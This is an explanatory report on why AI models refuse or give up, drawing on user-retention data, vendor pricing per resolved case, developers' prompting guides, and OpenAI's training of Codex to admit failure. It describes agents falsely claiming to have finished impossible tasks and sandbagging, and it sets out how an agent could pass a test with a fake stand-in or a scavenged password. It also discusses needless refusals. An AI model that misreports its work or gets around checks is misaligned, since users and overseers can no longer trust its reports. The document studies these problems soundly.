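Users give up nothing by rating a reply, so their behaviour may be a better guide to the cost of a refusal. Kireyev used two public collections of chatbot conversations to see whether users wrote again after the model's first reply. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where people tried many models between April and August 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that served OpenAI's models, and the study uses its conversations from 2023 to 2025.

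The analysis covers only English conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool gave the first message at least a slight score for harmful content, so most of the refusals are probably policy refusals.

People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model replies, so simply comparing refused users with the rest would exaggerate the effect of refusals. With Koala-13b, an openly available model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the prompts. The method relies on models' replies being partly random, so that the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. For instance, ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotizes another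 into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Few prompts recur so exactly, so the main estimate also uses statistical predictions based on the content of the prompt and its moderation score. For each conversation, let Y be 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. Let m be the predicted chance that the user would write again if the model complied, e the predicted chance that the model would refuse, and s the share of all conversations in which it did refuse. Then

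- a refused conversation contributes (Y − m)/s;
- any other conversation contributes −[e/(1 − e)] × (Y − m)/s, which corrects for errors in the predictions.

The average of all the contributions estimates how much the refusals changed the chance of writing again among users who received one. In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, the user left, m was 0.293 and s was 0.163, so the conversation contributed −1.80. The average over all 36,410 conversations with that model was −0.134, a fall of 13.4 percentage points.

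The study covers 15 models, some of which appear in more than one sample of conversations. Thirteen combinations of model and sample had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate, and seven of these showed a clear loss. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from figures in Kireyev's check for labelling errors. Vicuna is another openly available model.

| Model and sample | Expected to write again if answered | Wrote again after a refusal | Change in points (95% interval) |
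|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 28% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| GPT-4o, extra risky prompts | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

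In these samples, between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have written again stopped after a refusal. The two GPT-4o rows differ much more in percentage points than as proportions (42% and 29%), because fewer users in the second sample would have continued without a refusal. The effect seems to shrink over time across the three GPT-4 versions, though their intervals overlap too much to be sure.

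The other six combinations showed no distinguishable effect, though refusals may still have done harm in some of them. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, the estimate was −4.9 points, with an interval from −11.5 to 1.8. For GPT-4.1 mini it was −0.2 points, but only about 2% of users there were expected to write again even without a refusal, so a refusal could barely lower that share. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive estimate of 8.2 points, with a very wide interval. Many of its users were persistent, and 41% of their next messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again.

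All these estimates assume that nothing beyond a prompt's measured content and risk affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. For six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven. Another language model labeled the refusals. When Kireyev used a different classifier, he still found clear losses for the three GPT-4 versions but not for Vicuna-13b.

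A larger difficulty is that writing again doesn't reliably show whether a user was satisfied. After a refusal, 58% of the non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the request, and about 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Those users stayed but weren't satisfied. Most users who got an answer didn't write again either, and many of them presumably had what they wanted.

Users who leave a conversation have not necessarily left the service. In the three largest WildChat samples, both prompts came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs, so often one person had sent nearly the same prompt more than once. In one pair, a user sent the same question twice within a month, gave up when the model refused, and carried on when it answered. If someone opens a new conversation and tries again, the first conversation still counts as abandoned. Kireyev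 therefore presents the estimates as harm within the conversation and makes no claim about closed accounts.

Users can get more refusals without any update to the model, so they cannot tell from a rise in refusals alone that it has changed. In the logs, the November GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of the sampled prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, although the model version was fixed. The rate most likely rose because people were sending different prompts.

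### From chat replies to long tasks

None of these studies tested an agent that works for 20 minutes and then reports that the task can't be done. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closest in wording, because the system refused by saying it couldn't answer. But the researchers assigned those refusals to questions with known answers. Someone who asks whether brown sugar is healthier than white and is told that the system can't answer has good reason to be annoyed. All of these refusals belong with the declines on feasible tasks in the grid of feasible and infeasible tasks, so the scores near 1.2 measure how users rate needless declines. A correct decline might score higher, especially if the user can see that it is correct.

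An agent can also give a much more useful reason for declining than the experiment's chatbot, whose "I found conflicting information" leaves the user with nothing to do. If an agent says "The database password you gave me has expired," the user knows what to fix. But a decline on a long task may come after the user has waited and paid for computing, and it may leave half-finished changes behind. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger.

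Participants who read a false statement about swallowing gum had no reason to check it, whereas code that doesn't work often fails when somebody runs it. As an illustration, suppose users rate a failed attempt 2.98 when they don't notice the failure, as they did a hallucination, and 1 when they do. A decline with a reason, rated 1.91, then gets the better rating on average if users notice more than 54% of failures before they rate. A bare decline, rated 1.23, does so only if they notice more than 88%. Users will therefore rate false completions higher the moment an agent stops than a week later, when they have had time to notice more of the failures.

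It is even harder to infer lost revenue from these ratings. Both chatbots in Kireyev's data were free, and many of their users were enthusiasts testing what the models would do. Participants in the two experiments were paid to complete them. Zheng and colleagues found that direct refusals lowered participants' stated willingness to use the model again, but each answer followed a single reply to a request the participant had been told to imagine. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, overall ratings, which included intention to use the system again, barely changed. They also cite Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), who found that people judged a system that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

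Some evidence that people abandon a tool for good comes from an older kind of chatbot. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and others, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single exchange where the conversation failed to progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. Like an agent's users, those customers wanted to get something done. The figures don't show that the failures caused the departures, since many people might have stopped using the bot anyway. They also cover every kind of breakdown, of which an honest admission of inability is only one. It is plausible that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know", but none of these studies tests this.

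### How ratings would enter training

For training, a low rating can matter even if no customer ever leaves. In preference training, the second model that a developer fits to raters' choices, known as a reward model, gives each reply a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

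As a made-up example, suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a refusal 95% of the time, and a wrong but plausible answer to a refusal 80% of the time. If the refusal scores 0, the correct answer scores about 2.9 and the wrong one about 1.4. Guessing then always scores higher than refusing, even when the guess is certain to be wrong. In the decision rule for declining, this is the case where a decline is penalized more than a failure.

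If raters can spot wrong answers and prefer the refusal 70% of the time, a wrong answer scores about −0.85, and the model scores higher by refusing whenever its chance of being right is below about 22%. So the reward model can favour honest declines only if raters prefer them to wrong answers more than half the time.

Nahar and colleagues expect raters to fail that test. In their example, a rater sees two replies to a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One wrongly names State College, and the other says the model isn't confident enough to answer. The rater may suspect that the first is wrong and still choose it because it is concrete. Training on many such choices would then reward guessing. The study didn't test this argument, since participants rated replies one at a time and nobody trained a model on the results. The argument also assumes that a developer's raters behave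 like ordinary users, but a developer can hire experts, give them time to check the answers, or instruct them to prefer an honest refusal to a made-up answer.

There is evidence that reward models don't simply copy what users like. Zheng and colleagues had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o score their five styles of reply. When the request had a malicious motive, several of the six ranked direct refusal first, although the human participants liked it least. Partial compliance, the participants' favourite form of refusal, often came last. The scorers also disagreed with one another. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance first on requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive.

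Policy refusals therefore still earn reward even though users dislike them, probably because the people who built the training data wanted models to refuse harmful requests. An honest "I can't do this" may not be protected from users' dislike in this way, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether it is. It would be even less protected where a developer bases reward on live users' reactions, as Cursor did in 2026, because those users aren't following rating instructions.

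## Customer-service agents paid per resolved case

Companies that handle many customer questions can buy an AI agent that answers by chat, email or phone and passes the cases it can't settle to their own staff. Several vendors charge for each case the agent resolves and usually nothing for a case it hands back. Researchers can therefore read the cost of a decline from the vendor's price list, whereas for a general chatbot they have to infer it from low ratings and abandoned conversations.

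### What counts as a resolved case

The most detailed public terms are for Fin, an agent that the software company Intercom launched in 2023. Intercom renamed itself after the agent in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* that Salesforce had completed its purchase of the company by 10 September.

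Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "That helped". Otherwise, Fin assumes the issue is resolved if it has given an answer and the customer leaves without asking for more help. In *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*, Abbas (2026), writing for a rival vendor, says the customer must be silent for 24 hours. If a frustrated customer leaves, the conversation therefore counts as resolved unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over first.

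The vendor usually earns nothing when Fin hands a conversation to a person, whether because the customer asked for one, Fin couldn't resolve the question, or one of the buyer's general escalation rules required it. The same applies when Fin replies that it doesn't have the answer and a member of staff steps in. If Fin instead gives a wrong answer and the customer quietly gives up, the vendor earns $0.99.

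The main exception is a handover the buyer has planned. Buyers can write a Procedure, a set of steps for a particular kind of case, and end it with an instruction to pass the case to a person. Fin charges $0.99 for completing one. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, also from a rival vendor, dates this charge to late 2025, when Fin began pricing "outcomes" instead of resolutions. Handing over the same doubtful refund could therefore cost the buyer $0.99 if the instruction is in a Procedure, or nothing if it is in the general escalation rules.

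Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, applies a stricter test. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted the cases its agents work on into three tiers:

- an assisted escalation, where a person finishes the case, is free;
- a contained resolution, where the customer asks for nothing more but nothing confirms that the agent solved the problem, is also free;
- a verified resolution, which Zendesk charges for, requires 72 hours without a follow-up and then a check by a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request.

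Zendesk uses a language model to check whether each case was resolved. The check can catch cases where the customer left after a useless answer, which buyers had complained about under Zendesk's older rules. In May 2024, one buyer asked in the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* why conversations where "the user just left" counted as resolutions. However, the model processes only the text, so a confident wrong answer may pass, and Zendesk itself runs the check that determines whether it gets paid. Buyers have to ask Zendesk's sales staff for the price.

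Sierra, another vendor, agrees with each buyer on what counts as an outcome. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that an escalated case is free "in most cases", but doesn't list the exceptions or any prices. It suggests charging per conversation for agents that mainly greet and route customers, presumably because a handover is their intended result.

### Salesforce's three prices

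Salesforce sells agents on a platform called Agentforce. Its *Agentforce Pricing* lists three ways to pay for a customer-service agent: $2 per conversation, 10 cents per action (such as looking up an order), or $2 per resolution with a ready-made product called Help Agent. The per-resolution option is the newest. Salesforce announced it in June 2026 for release in July.

According to *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president at Salesforce, said the company can charge for a Help Agent session only if it meets three conditions. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The session must also end without a handover, unless the customer gives explicitly positive feedback.

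At the launch, Salesforce promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", as Martin reported in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*. Under the rules, this promise covers only customers who say they are unhappy. If a customer leaves without saying anything, a chat counts as resolved after two hours and a phone call after ten minutes. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next.

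The other two prices don't depend on the result. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, warns that buyers who pay per conversation may still be charged after the agent has handed the case to a person, and advises them to negotiate an exclusion or a lower rate before signing. A vendor paid this way loses nothing when its agent hands over a case, and saves on computing if the agent does so early.

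A vendor that charges per action is paid even when its agent fails. When a customer asks where an order is, Salesforce's example agent performs two actions, which cost 20 cents. An agent that performed five actions and still failed would cost 50 cents. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* argues that charging for consumption gives a vendor an incentive to drive up usage. Sierra is promoting its own way of charging, but these prices support this argument.

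### What 1,000 extra handovers cost

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 conversations a month and its agent resolves 60% of them. The buyer then sets the agent to hand over doubtful cases sooner, and the share falls to 50%.

| Terms | Vendor's revenue at 60% | Vendor's revenue at 50% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, $0.99 per resolution | $5,940 | $4,950 | $990 |
| Help Agent, $2 per resolution | $12,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
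| Agentforce, $2 per conversation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The last row assumes that Salesforce charges in full for conversations that end in a handover. Fin's vendor loses a sixth of its revenue from this buyer if the extra handovers come from general escalation rules, but loses nothing if they all come from Procedures.

The buyer's costs change far more. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the cost of a case handled by a person at roughly $10 to $15. At that rate, sending 1,000 more cases to the buyer's staff costs $10,000 to $15,000. The buyer saves $990 in Fin fees, so it ends up $9,010 to $14,010 worse off. Sacra's figure is a rough estimate from an investor-research site, and real costs will vary with wages and case difficulty. Still, the buyer would lose less than the vendor only if a human-handled case cost less than $2.

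Sierra says that paying for outcomes aligns the vendor's incentives with the buyer's, and in this example both do lose money from extra handovers. But the calculation assumes that the agent really resolved those 1,000 cases. If 400 of those customers instead got a wrong answer and gave up, the buyer is paying $9,010 to $14,010 to help 400 people, or about $23 to $35 each. That may be cheap for a bank whose agent gave wrong advice about a disputed payment, but too expensive for a shop whose customer couldn't get a discount code to work.

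Suppose each attempt at a doubtful case uses 10 cents of computing, a made-up figure. At Fin's price, the vendor earns 89 cents after computing if the agent succeeds, loses 10 cents if it fails, and earns nothing if it hands the case over immediately. By the decision rule for declining, the vendor gains from a handover only when the agent's chance of success is below about 10%. If 30% of customers who get a wrong answer never return, and the vendor is paid for those cases as resolved, it earns about 20 cents on an average failed attempt and never gains from handing over.

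### What limits the incentive

Some of the billing rules reduce what a vendor can earn from failures. Fin deducts a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The rule doesn't explicitly cover customers who start a new conversation or call instead. Fin also doesn't charge when its last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, so the vendor can't earn money from an agent that keeps asking questions until people give up. The rules protect buyers less when a customer asks for a person and the buyer has set Fin to collect information before handing over. Sher says Fin counts that case as resolved if the customer then stops replying.

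Failed attempts cost the vendor more when customers persist. Peter Chittum, editor-in-chief of the news site Salesforce Ben, told Martin that paying per resolution is viable only if computing is cheap and the agent usually succeeds, because customers can otherwise use many tokens without reaching a resolution. When a case is hopeless and the customer won't leave, the vendor does better to hand the case over early.

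Vendors that also sell help-desk software have another reason to tolerate handovers. They charge for each staff member who uses the software, so cases that need a person sustain demand for licences. Sierra, which sells no such licences, makes this argument against its older rivals, saying a more effective agent would reduce their licence income. The argument applies only partly to Fin, because buyers can also run it on another company's help desk.

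Buyers have the most direct control, because they write the escalation rules and can check the conversations they paid for. Sher advises them to consider rules that make Fin hand over when it detects frustration, although this would reduce Fin's revenue. But buyers also want to keep cases away from their staff, because most of the savings come from doing so. ITPro reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has said his company cut 4,000 customer-service roles in favour of AI agents.

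A buyer who judges an agent by its resolution rate may also miss the problem. Zendesk says in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that the reported rate now includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones, though the company still charges only for verified ones. If 450 of 1,000 conversations end in verified resolutions and 150 in contained ones, this change raises the reported rate from 45% to 60%, even though the agent behaves the same as before. Nobody has confirmed that the 150 contained cases were solved.

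Staikos, a critic of Salesforce's new pricing quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, expects buyers to learn quickly that "resolved" and "valuable" aren't the same thing. Satisfaction surveys could help buyers see the difference, if they reach customers who left without saying anything. But people rate refusals poorly, so a survey sent straight after the chat could favour an agent that guesses.

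A legal right to reach a person would also restrain vendors and buyers by requiring them to transfer customers who ask. It would do little for customers who believe a wrong answer and leave satisfied.

### Whether the pricing changes how often agents hand over

The vendors' terms document the incentive to avoid handovers, but its effect on how often agents hand over is undocumented. Fin claims a 76% resolution rate across more than 12,000 buyers, according to ITPro, and Salesforce says Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Neither figure shows what the rate would have been under different pricing, and both companies' billing rules can count a customer who gave up as a resolution.

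Salesforce is well placed to compare agents sold per conversation with agents sold per resolution, since it offers both. It would have to give both kinds the same questions, because buyers choose their own terms and those with easy questions may prefer to pay per resolution. It would also have to check whether the answers were right, because an agent that hands over to a person less often may be guessing more or may be better at the job.

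Any effect on training would be most direct at Fin, which uses its own model, Apex, built for customer support. Fin forgoes $0.99 when its agent hands over a case, and it can also decide what Apex learns about handing over. It could raise its revenue by training Apex to answer more questions correctly or to hand over less readily, and its published terms don't show which it does.

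## What developers tell their models about giving up

Buyers of customer-service agents write their own rules for when the agent hands over to a person. Programmers who build agents on a general-purpose model write similar rules in the system prompt, and the model's developer publishes guides with instructions they can copy. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents on how their models should behave in general, which include rules on honesty. A model developer can therefore ask for persistence in its guide and for candour about failure in the longer document.

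### "Keep going" and its measured gain

In OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, published in 2025, the company recommends three reminders for every agent's prompt:

- persistence, which reads "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and lets the agent end its turn only when it is sure the problem is solved;
- tool use, which tells the agent to read files instead of guessing what is in them;
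- planning, which is optional and tells the agent to think before and after each use of a tool.

OpenAI reports that the three instructions together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests a model's fixes for real bugs in open-source projects, by close to 20%. It credits explicit planning with a 4% gain. The "keep going" line and the tool reminder may account for most of the rest, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for persistence, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

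The size of the gain is also ambiguous. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems. Assuming that score includes the gain, the model would have solved about 46% without the reminders if OpenAI means a relative increase, or about 35% if it means percentage points.

Every problem in this benchmark has a known solution, because a programmer once fixed the bug. An agent that gives up scores nothing, so the benchmark can show the benefit of persistence but not the downsides of persistence on an infeasible task. OpenAI got its best score with a prompt that tells the agent never to end its turn without a solution and says in capital letters that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. That is true of the benchmark, but OpenAI recommends the same general pattern for any agentic task, and a programmer usually can't promise an agent that its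 task is feasible.

In the same guide, however, OpenAI suggests requiring a chatbot that answers only from supplied documents to say so when it lacks the information to answer, even if the user insists.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, also from 2025, words the persistence instruction more strongly: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty." It tells the agent to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and record it for the user to read afterwards. OpenAI reports no measured gain from this version. Its *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* offers the same text as a remedy for a model that can be "overly deferential".

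OpenAI offers this persistence instruction only to programmers who want their agents to act more autonomously. For those who want less autonomy, it offers other instructions, including one that normally limits the agent to two tool calls. It also advises programmers to define when the agent may hand the task back to the user. A shopping agent, for example, should be quick to check with the user before paying but should rarely check before searching. This matches the decision rule for declining, with a separate cost of failure, L, for each tool. A mistaken payment does far more harm than a wasted search, so it is worth asking before paying even when the agent is fairly confident.

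Early stopping was still a problem in November 2025, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* warned that the model may end long tasks before reaching a complete solution and sometimes keeps answers too short to be complete. The guide suggests telling the agent that it is "very bad to leave the user hanging" so that they have to ask again. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, for its coding models, asks for working code and not just a plan.

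### Conditions for stopping

The later guides give more detail about when an agent should stop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* suggests that an agent proceed without asking when the user's intent is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk. The agent should ask if the step is irreversible, affects something outside its workspace, or requires either sensitive information it doesn't have or a choice that would materially change the result.

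OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises programmers to keep words like "never" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules, and to use decision rules for judgments such as when to keep trying. Its sample customer-service prompt requires the final answer to list any blockers. Its template for longer prompts has a place for rules on when to "retry, fallback, abstain, ask, or stop". OpenAI doesn't mention honesty in its reasons for loosening the instructions. It says that earlier models needed more help staying on track, and that the extra detail can now get in the way.

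OpenAI uses stricter stopping rules when it doesn't want an agent to improvise. Its *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* covers the narrow job of moving existing software to a new model. It tells the agent to mark the job as blocked and report why if the move would require wider code changes, and to answer "unknown" if the software's compatibility is unclear.

Adding instructions had improved GPT-4.1's results, but GPT-5.6 did better with fewer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the shorter prompts left out any persistence instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of those instructions. Still, the gain from GPT-4.1 is a poor guide to how the same wording would affect a newer model.

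GPT-6 Astra brought back the complaint about needless questions. *Using GPT-6* explains that OpenAI designed the model to ask when the answer could change the result, so it may stop where a user expects it to make an assumption and carry on. Several of the suggested prompts counter this. One tells the agent not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens", which is close to what users mean by laziness. Another tells it to do all the authorized preparation before asking for approval, so that the user has something finished to approve.

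OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for a later model, suggests a prompt that tells the agent to keep working except in specified cases. If the agent is about to end with a plan or a routine question, it should take the next step itself, provided it has authorization. It may stop to ask when it is "concretely blocked", the task has changed significantly, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the agent send a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. This makes asking less disruptive, because the user no longer returns after an hour to find that the agent stopped in the first minute.

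Some early stops come from software errors rather than the model's judgment. Since GPT-5.4, programmers have been able to label each message as a progress update or a final answer. OpenAI warns that if their software drops the label, it can treat an opening remark such as "I'll inspect the logs" as the final answer. This looks like laziness to the user, but a prompt telling the model to persist wouldn't fix it.

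### Anthropic's narrower instructions

Anthropic's advice on early stopping addresses a more specific cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic explained in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model may start wrapping up its work as it approaches that limit. In Claude Code, reaching the limit doesn't end the task, because the harness condenses the earlier conversation and continues. In its sample prompt, Anthropic explains this to the model and tells it "do not stop tasks early" because of the limit. The instruction doesn't cover other reasons for stopping, so an agent that lacks a password it needs could still say so.

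Anthropic's more recent guidance puts less weight on instructions of any kind. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. If those tests contain only feasible tasks, as SWE-bench Verified does, they wouldn't show whether the shorter prompt changed how well Claude declines infeasible ones. The summary at the top of Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists topics such as verbosity, task scoping and delegation, but not early stopping. Anthropic may no longer consider early stopping a common problem, or may treat it as part of task scoping.

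### The rules on honest declining

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, describes the general behaviour the company wants from its models. In the first version, OpenAI asks models to take on laborious tasks without complaint, and to prefer a usable result, such as code that runs, over a partial one that the user has to finish. That version appeared about four months after OpenAI announced the fix for GPT-4 Turbo's laziness. It describes almost exactly what users who complained about the laziness had wanted, though it doesn't mention their complaints.

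The first Model Spec also ranks answers to factual questions from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rated refusals below false answers. If OpenAI trained only on ratings like theirs, it would be working against its own ranking.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to be forthright about what they know, can do and have done, and treats deliberately leaving out important information as a form of deception. A model should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It must not sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the best the model can do.

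Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes over-refusal and excessive caution as risks just as real as harm or dishonesty. It says that failing to help usually has drawbacks, even when it is justified. It also says that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which supports the company's mission, but that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value that success for its own sake.

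Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task without giving a reason, as long as it is open about declining. Handing over a weaker result while pretending otherwise counts as dishonesty. When Claude meets an obstacle during long-running work, such as a failed test or a denied permission, it should be wary of reasoning its way to a conclusion that would let it finish some version of the task. It may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard.

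Both companies therefore treat declining a task needlessly as a fault and underperforming without saying so as a form of deception. Anthropic goes further and explicitly approves of a model saying partway through a task that it can't complete it, which is the kind of decline users are most likely to mistake for laziness.

### An agent without the password

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a failing test. The test uploads an invoice to a storage service, but the agent's machine doesn't have the password for that service. The agent finds and corrects a bug in the upload code. The test still can't log in, so the agent can't tell whether the correction works. It could now

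- report the correction, explain that it couldn't complete the test, and name the missing password;
- replace the storage service with a stand-in that accepts every upload, which makes the test pass;
- search the machine for another password that happens to work;
- keep trying until the harness ends the run.

The table applies each text to this case.

| Text | What it implies here | Room for a reported stop |
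|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 benchmark prompt | Keep working and testing until the problem is solved | None |
| GPT-5 persistence prompt | Find the most reasonable approach and continue | None in the prompt, though OpenAI advises programmers to define exceptions |
| GPT-5.1 persistence prompt | Carry the work through to verification "whenever feasible" | Yes, because verification isn't feasible |
| GPT-5.4 follow-through policy | Ask, because the next step needs missing sensitive information | Yes |
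| GPT-5.5 advice on checking work | Explain why the test couldn't run and describe the next best check | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 task-completion prompt | Do everything that doesn't need the password, then ask for it | Yes, because the agent is blocked |
| Model Spec | Help as far as possible and disclose what remains undone | Yes |
| Claude's constitution | Report the obstacle and leave safeguards alone | Yes |

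The GPT-4.1 prompt forbids the first option, an honest stop, and leaves three worse ones, though it doesn't tell the agent to lie. An agent that follows the prompt literally might choose the stand-in, since the test would then pass. Programmers often test with stand-ins, and using one here is fine if the agent discloses it. If the agent reports only that the test now passes, it is falsely claiming to have completed the task. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which makes a missing exception more serious.

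The GPT-5 prompt is less clear. It bans the agent from handing back a task because of uncertainty, but that may not cover a missing password, since an agent can reasonably assume something like the name of the invoice file but can't assume a password. But the prompt also allows the agent to finish only when it is sure the problem is solved, and here it can't be sure.

OpenAI's own test prompts for GPT-5 combine instructions to persist with exceptions for obstacles OpenAI could foresee. The prompt for a retail agent contains the "keep going" line, but also tells the agent to transfer the customer to a person if its available actions can't handle the request. The prompt for command-line tasks has the persistence rules too, but tells the agent to politely inform the user that the setup is broken if a particular code check still doesn't work after a few retries.

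OpenAI's formatting advice for GPT-5.1 contains a less obvious conflict. To keep final messages short, one sample prompt instructs a coding agent to omit test logs and notes about unavailable tools unless the user asked for them or the problem blocks the change. Here the missing password blocks only the test, so the agent could follow the rule and report the corrected code without mentioning that it couldn't check it. The programmer might well assume that it had. The persistence prompt in the same guide calls for a clear explanation of outcomes, and the Model Spec's rule against misleading omissions would require the agent to mention the failed check. OpenAI presumably wanted to spare users unnecessary detail, but the model has to work out which instruction matters more. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide settles at least one such question by stating that honesty constraints "do not yield" to users'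 instructions about style or initiative.

None of the guides reports how agents behave in a case like this. When Chen and colleagues rewrote an agent's harness, its readiness to stop changed a great deal, so the instructions could have a large effect.

### The reasons developers give

The clearest reason for discouraging models from handing tasks back comes from a customer. The code-editor company Cursor tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes asked for clarification or next steps before acting, which OpenAI describes as "unnecessary friction" in longer tasks. Cursor fixed this by telling the agent that users see its edits as proposals and can reject them, so it should try a change first and ask afterwards. This is documented evidence that a business customer's dissatisfaction affected OpenAI's published advice. But the complaint was about a model needlessly asking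 permission for work it could do, in a setting where users can reject a wrong attempt with little more than a click.

OpenAI's other stated reasons are also about convenience. Users shouldn't have to follow up with "please do it", and tasks often finish sooner when approval comes last. The guides don't mention cancelled subscriptions, low ratings or the complaints about GPT-4 Turbo, though those complaints may well have influenced the advice, since it addresses the same behaviour.

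The guides are also evidence against the simplest account of commercial pressure, in which complaints push each new model to stop less than the last. OpenAI deliberately made its flagship GPT-6 model more likely to ask questions, then told customers how to reduce the behaviour. A developer can keep a model cautious by default and let customers ask for more persistence. OpenAI's change is only limited evidence about honest declines, because a model that asks more questions isn't necessarily more willing to say that a task can't be done.

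Developers can also use system prompts in training, but neither company's guides disclose which ones its models were trained with. If during training an agent is told never to stop and is rewarded only for passing tests, it might keep going even in products whose prompts allow it to stop.

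## OpenAI's attempts to train and score models for admitting failure

In several system cards, which are documents on a new model's safety tests and known risks, OpenAI reports rewarding models in training for admitting that they can't do a task. This is the clearest public evidence of a developer training models to decline honestly, and it counts against the idea that commercial pressure works only against such declines.

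### Codex and code that didn't exist

OpenAI launched Codex, a coding agent, in May 2025. It ran on codex-1, a version of the company's o3 model trained further on software engineering. The agent worked on a copy of the user's code in a container without internet access, then showed the user its proposed changes.

In early tests, OpenAI gave the agent extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist, and the agent often claimed to have finished them. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists this as one of four risks specific to the product. It says such claims threaten the product's usefulness and undermine trust, because users may believe that the agent has edited, built or deployed code when it hasn't. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want more honest declines. In the decision rule for declining, it judged L, the loss from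 a failed attempt, to be high when the agent hides the failure.

To change the behaviour, OpenAI introduced faults into real coding environments and generated artificial environments with similar faults. Some containers lacked files that the task needed, and others held a different codebase from the one the task assumed. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment and uncertainty, and penalized it for reporting results that didn't match its actions.

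Unlike most raters, a developer that has removed a file knows that "I couldn't find the file" is the right answer.

The reward values can determine whether a model scores higher by admitting failure or by falsely claiming success. Suppose, hypothetically, that a checker catches 60% of false completions on an impossible task. If passing earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a false claim averages 0.4 points and an honest admission gets 0. If the developer also gives 1 point for a correct admission and deducts 1 for each false claim caught, a false claim averages −0.2 points and an honest admission gets 1. OpenAI doesn't disclose the values it used.

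The agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task in 15% of test cases before this training and in 85% afterwards. The test cases were artificial and had the same sorts of unexpected files and code as the training, so the result doesn't show how often Codex admitted failure on real users' projects. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases there were.

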